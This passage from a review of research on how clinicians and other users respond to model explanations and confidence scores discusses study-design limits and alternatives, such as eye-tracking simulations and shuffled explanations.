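There is also little evidence on the effect of showing people a model's confidence scores. Alqaraawi and colleagues found no significant effect, but they did not test whether calibrated scores work better than uncalibrated ones. Uncalibrated scores from a class-biased model could easily make matters worse, since a false alarm looks more convincing with a stated probability of 0.97 than with 0.60.

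### From web surveys to professional work

A clinician answering a web survey has no patient to examine and faces no consequences for a mistake. Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician only three biased predictions, but a hospital might use the same model for years. Staff could learn from later test results that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in older people, or they could get used to the heat maps and stop looking at them. A single session cannot show which is more likely.

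The proportion of errors is also unrealistically high. Half of the predictions in that survey came from a biased model, and 8 of the 14 photographs in the cat and horse experiment were errors. People who see errors this often may become suspicious sooner than people using a model that is usually right.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* uses a more realistic design. Physicians examine a mannequin in a simulation suite, review the patient's data and prescribe treatment for sepsis, while an experimenter plays the nurse. Some of the model's recommendations are unsafe. Eye tracking can help to distinguish physicians who never looked at an explanation from those who looked and misunderstood it.

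Another useful study design keeps the model's advice but replaces its explanation. In ten cases, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* gave clinicians a model's recommended insulin dose with a shuffled explanation, without telling them it was faulty. If decisions are equally good with genuine and shuffled explanations, the content of the explanation probably isn't helping. The same substitution would work for a fake-image detector, tested with fact-checkers who can also look up a photograph's source and earlier copies, as they would at work.
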